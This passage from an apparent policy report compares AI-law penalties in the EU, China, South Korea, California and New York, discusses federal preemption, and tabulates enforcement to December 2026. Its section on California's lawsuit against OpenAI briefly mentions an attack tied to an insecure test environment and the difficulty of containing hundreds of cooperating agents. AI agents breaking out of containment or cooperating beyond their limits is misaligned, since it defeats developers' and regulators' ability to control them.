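Campaigns reach far more companies than the EU's slow individual cases. But the total does not show how many products were dangerous, how many merely lacked paperwork or how many owners had a fair chance to object. Companies may also become less careful once a campaign ends. In 2026 the police separately inspected services that had already completed filing.

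The main threat to a Chinese provider is having its service suspended. The 2023 Measures refer to existing laws for many penalties and let authorities order corrections or suspend a service. A suspension takes effect immediately, while authorities may impose a fine years after the breach.

South Korea has taken the gentlest approach, with a grace period for fines that lasts until at least 22 January 2027. This gives small companies time to learn the rules, but it makes less sense for the largest developers, which could easily afford both the compliance work and the law's small fines.

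### How large the penalties are

The table shows the maximum fines for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

| Law | Legal maximum | Amount for this company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $1.4 billion |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $600 million |
| AI Act, misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | $200 million |
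| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,000 |

The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is 0.005 per cent of this company's revenue. Delaying a profitable model by one day to finish a promised test could cost the company much more. Several violations would increase the total, and bad publicity may matter more than the fine, but the fine itself is too small to deter a company of this size.

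### California's case against OpenAI

Lawsuits can address conduct that an AI statute does not cover. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Three months earlier, a state official had said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report.

In a lawsuit, the state can usually demand internal documents and question staff under oath. This evidence could show whether engineers had warned that the test environment was insecure, which companies need not disclose in the reports they publish under SB 53. A court can also order a company to change its practices.

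But a lawsuit normally starts after something has gone wrong, and may take years. If the two sides settle, no court will decide what safeguards OpenAI should have had. If the case reaches judgment, the court will have to decide what a careful developer would have done in July 2026, when there was little agreement on how to contain hundreds of cooperating agents. California still has to prove its allegations.

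### Federal attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some broadband funding at risk for states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

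An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. In court, it could argue that a state law interferes with trade between states or conflicts with federal law. The second argument is weak against SB 53 while no federal statute covers the development of frontier models. A company might have a better chance if it argued that compulsory safety reports violate the First Amendment.

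Supporters of a single national law reasonably complain about the cost of many different rules. A developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, and New York and California already set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. But overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove most of the enforceable duties that American frontier developers now have. A federal law should impose at least comparable duties and provide for an agency able to enforce them.

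States also depend on federal cooperation for technical evidence. They have no right to see the NSA's classified benchmark, and CAISI's agreements are with the federal government. A state attorney general can hire experts, but without the developer's cooperation or a court order, they may have access only to the public version of a model.

### What authorities have enforced so far

The table covers public information up to early December 2026. A penalty here includes an order to remove or suspend a product.

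| Duty | Use of the rules so far | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|
| China's filing and content rules | Inspections and campaigns | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Information requests since August 2026 | None |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 | None |
| EU ban on non-consensual sexual images | Questions to app stores and platforms on the first day | None |
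| California SB 53 | The state receives incident reports confidentially | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Grace period for fines | None |
| New York City bias audits | The city reviewed 32 companies | None |

Most of these duties are less than 18 months old, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence that authorities are unwilling to act. It is stronger evidence in New York City, where the law has been in force since July 2023.

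The Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. Until it completes one, nobody will know whether its staff can get full access to a leading model and find a danger that the developer missed.
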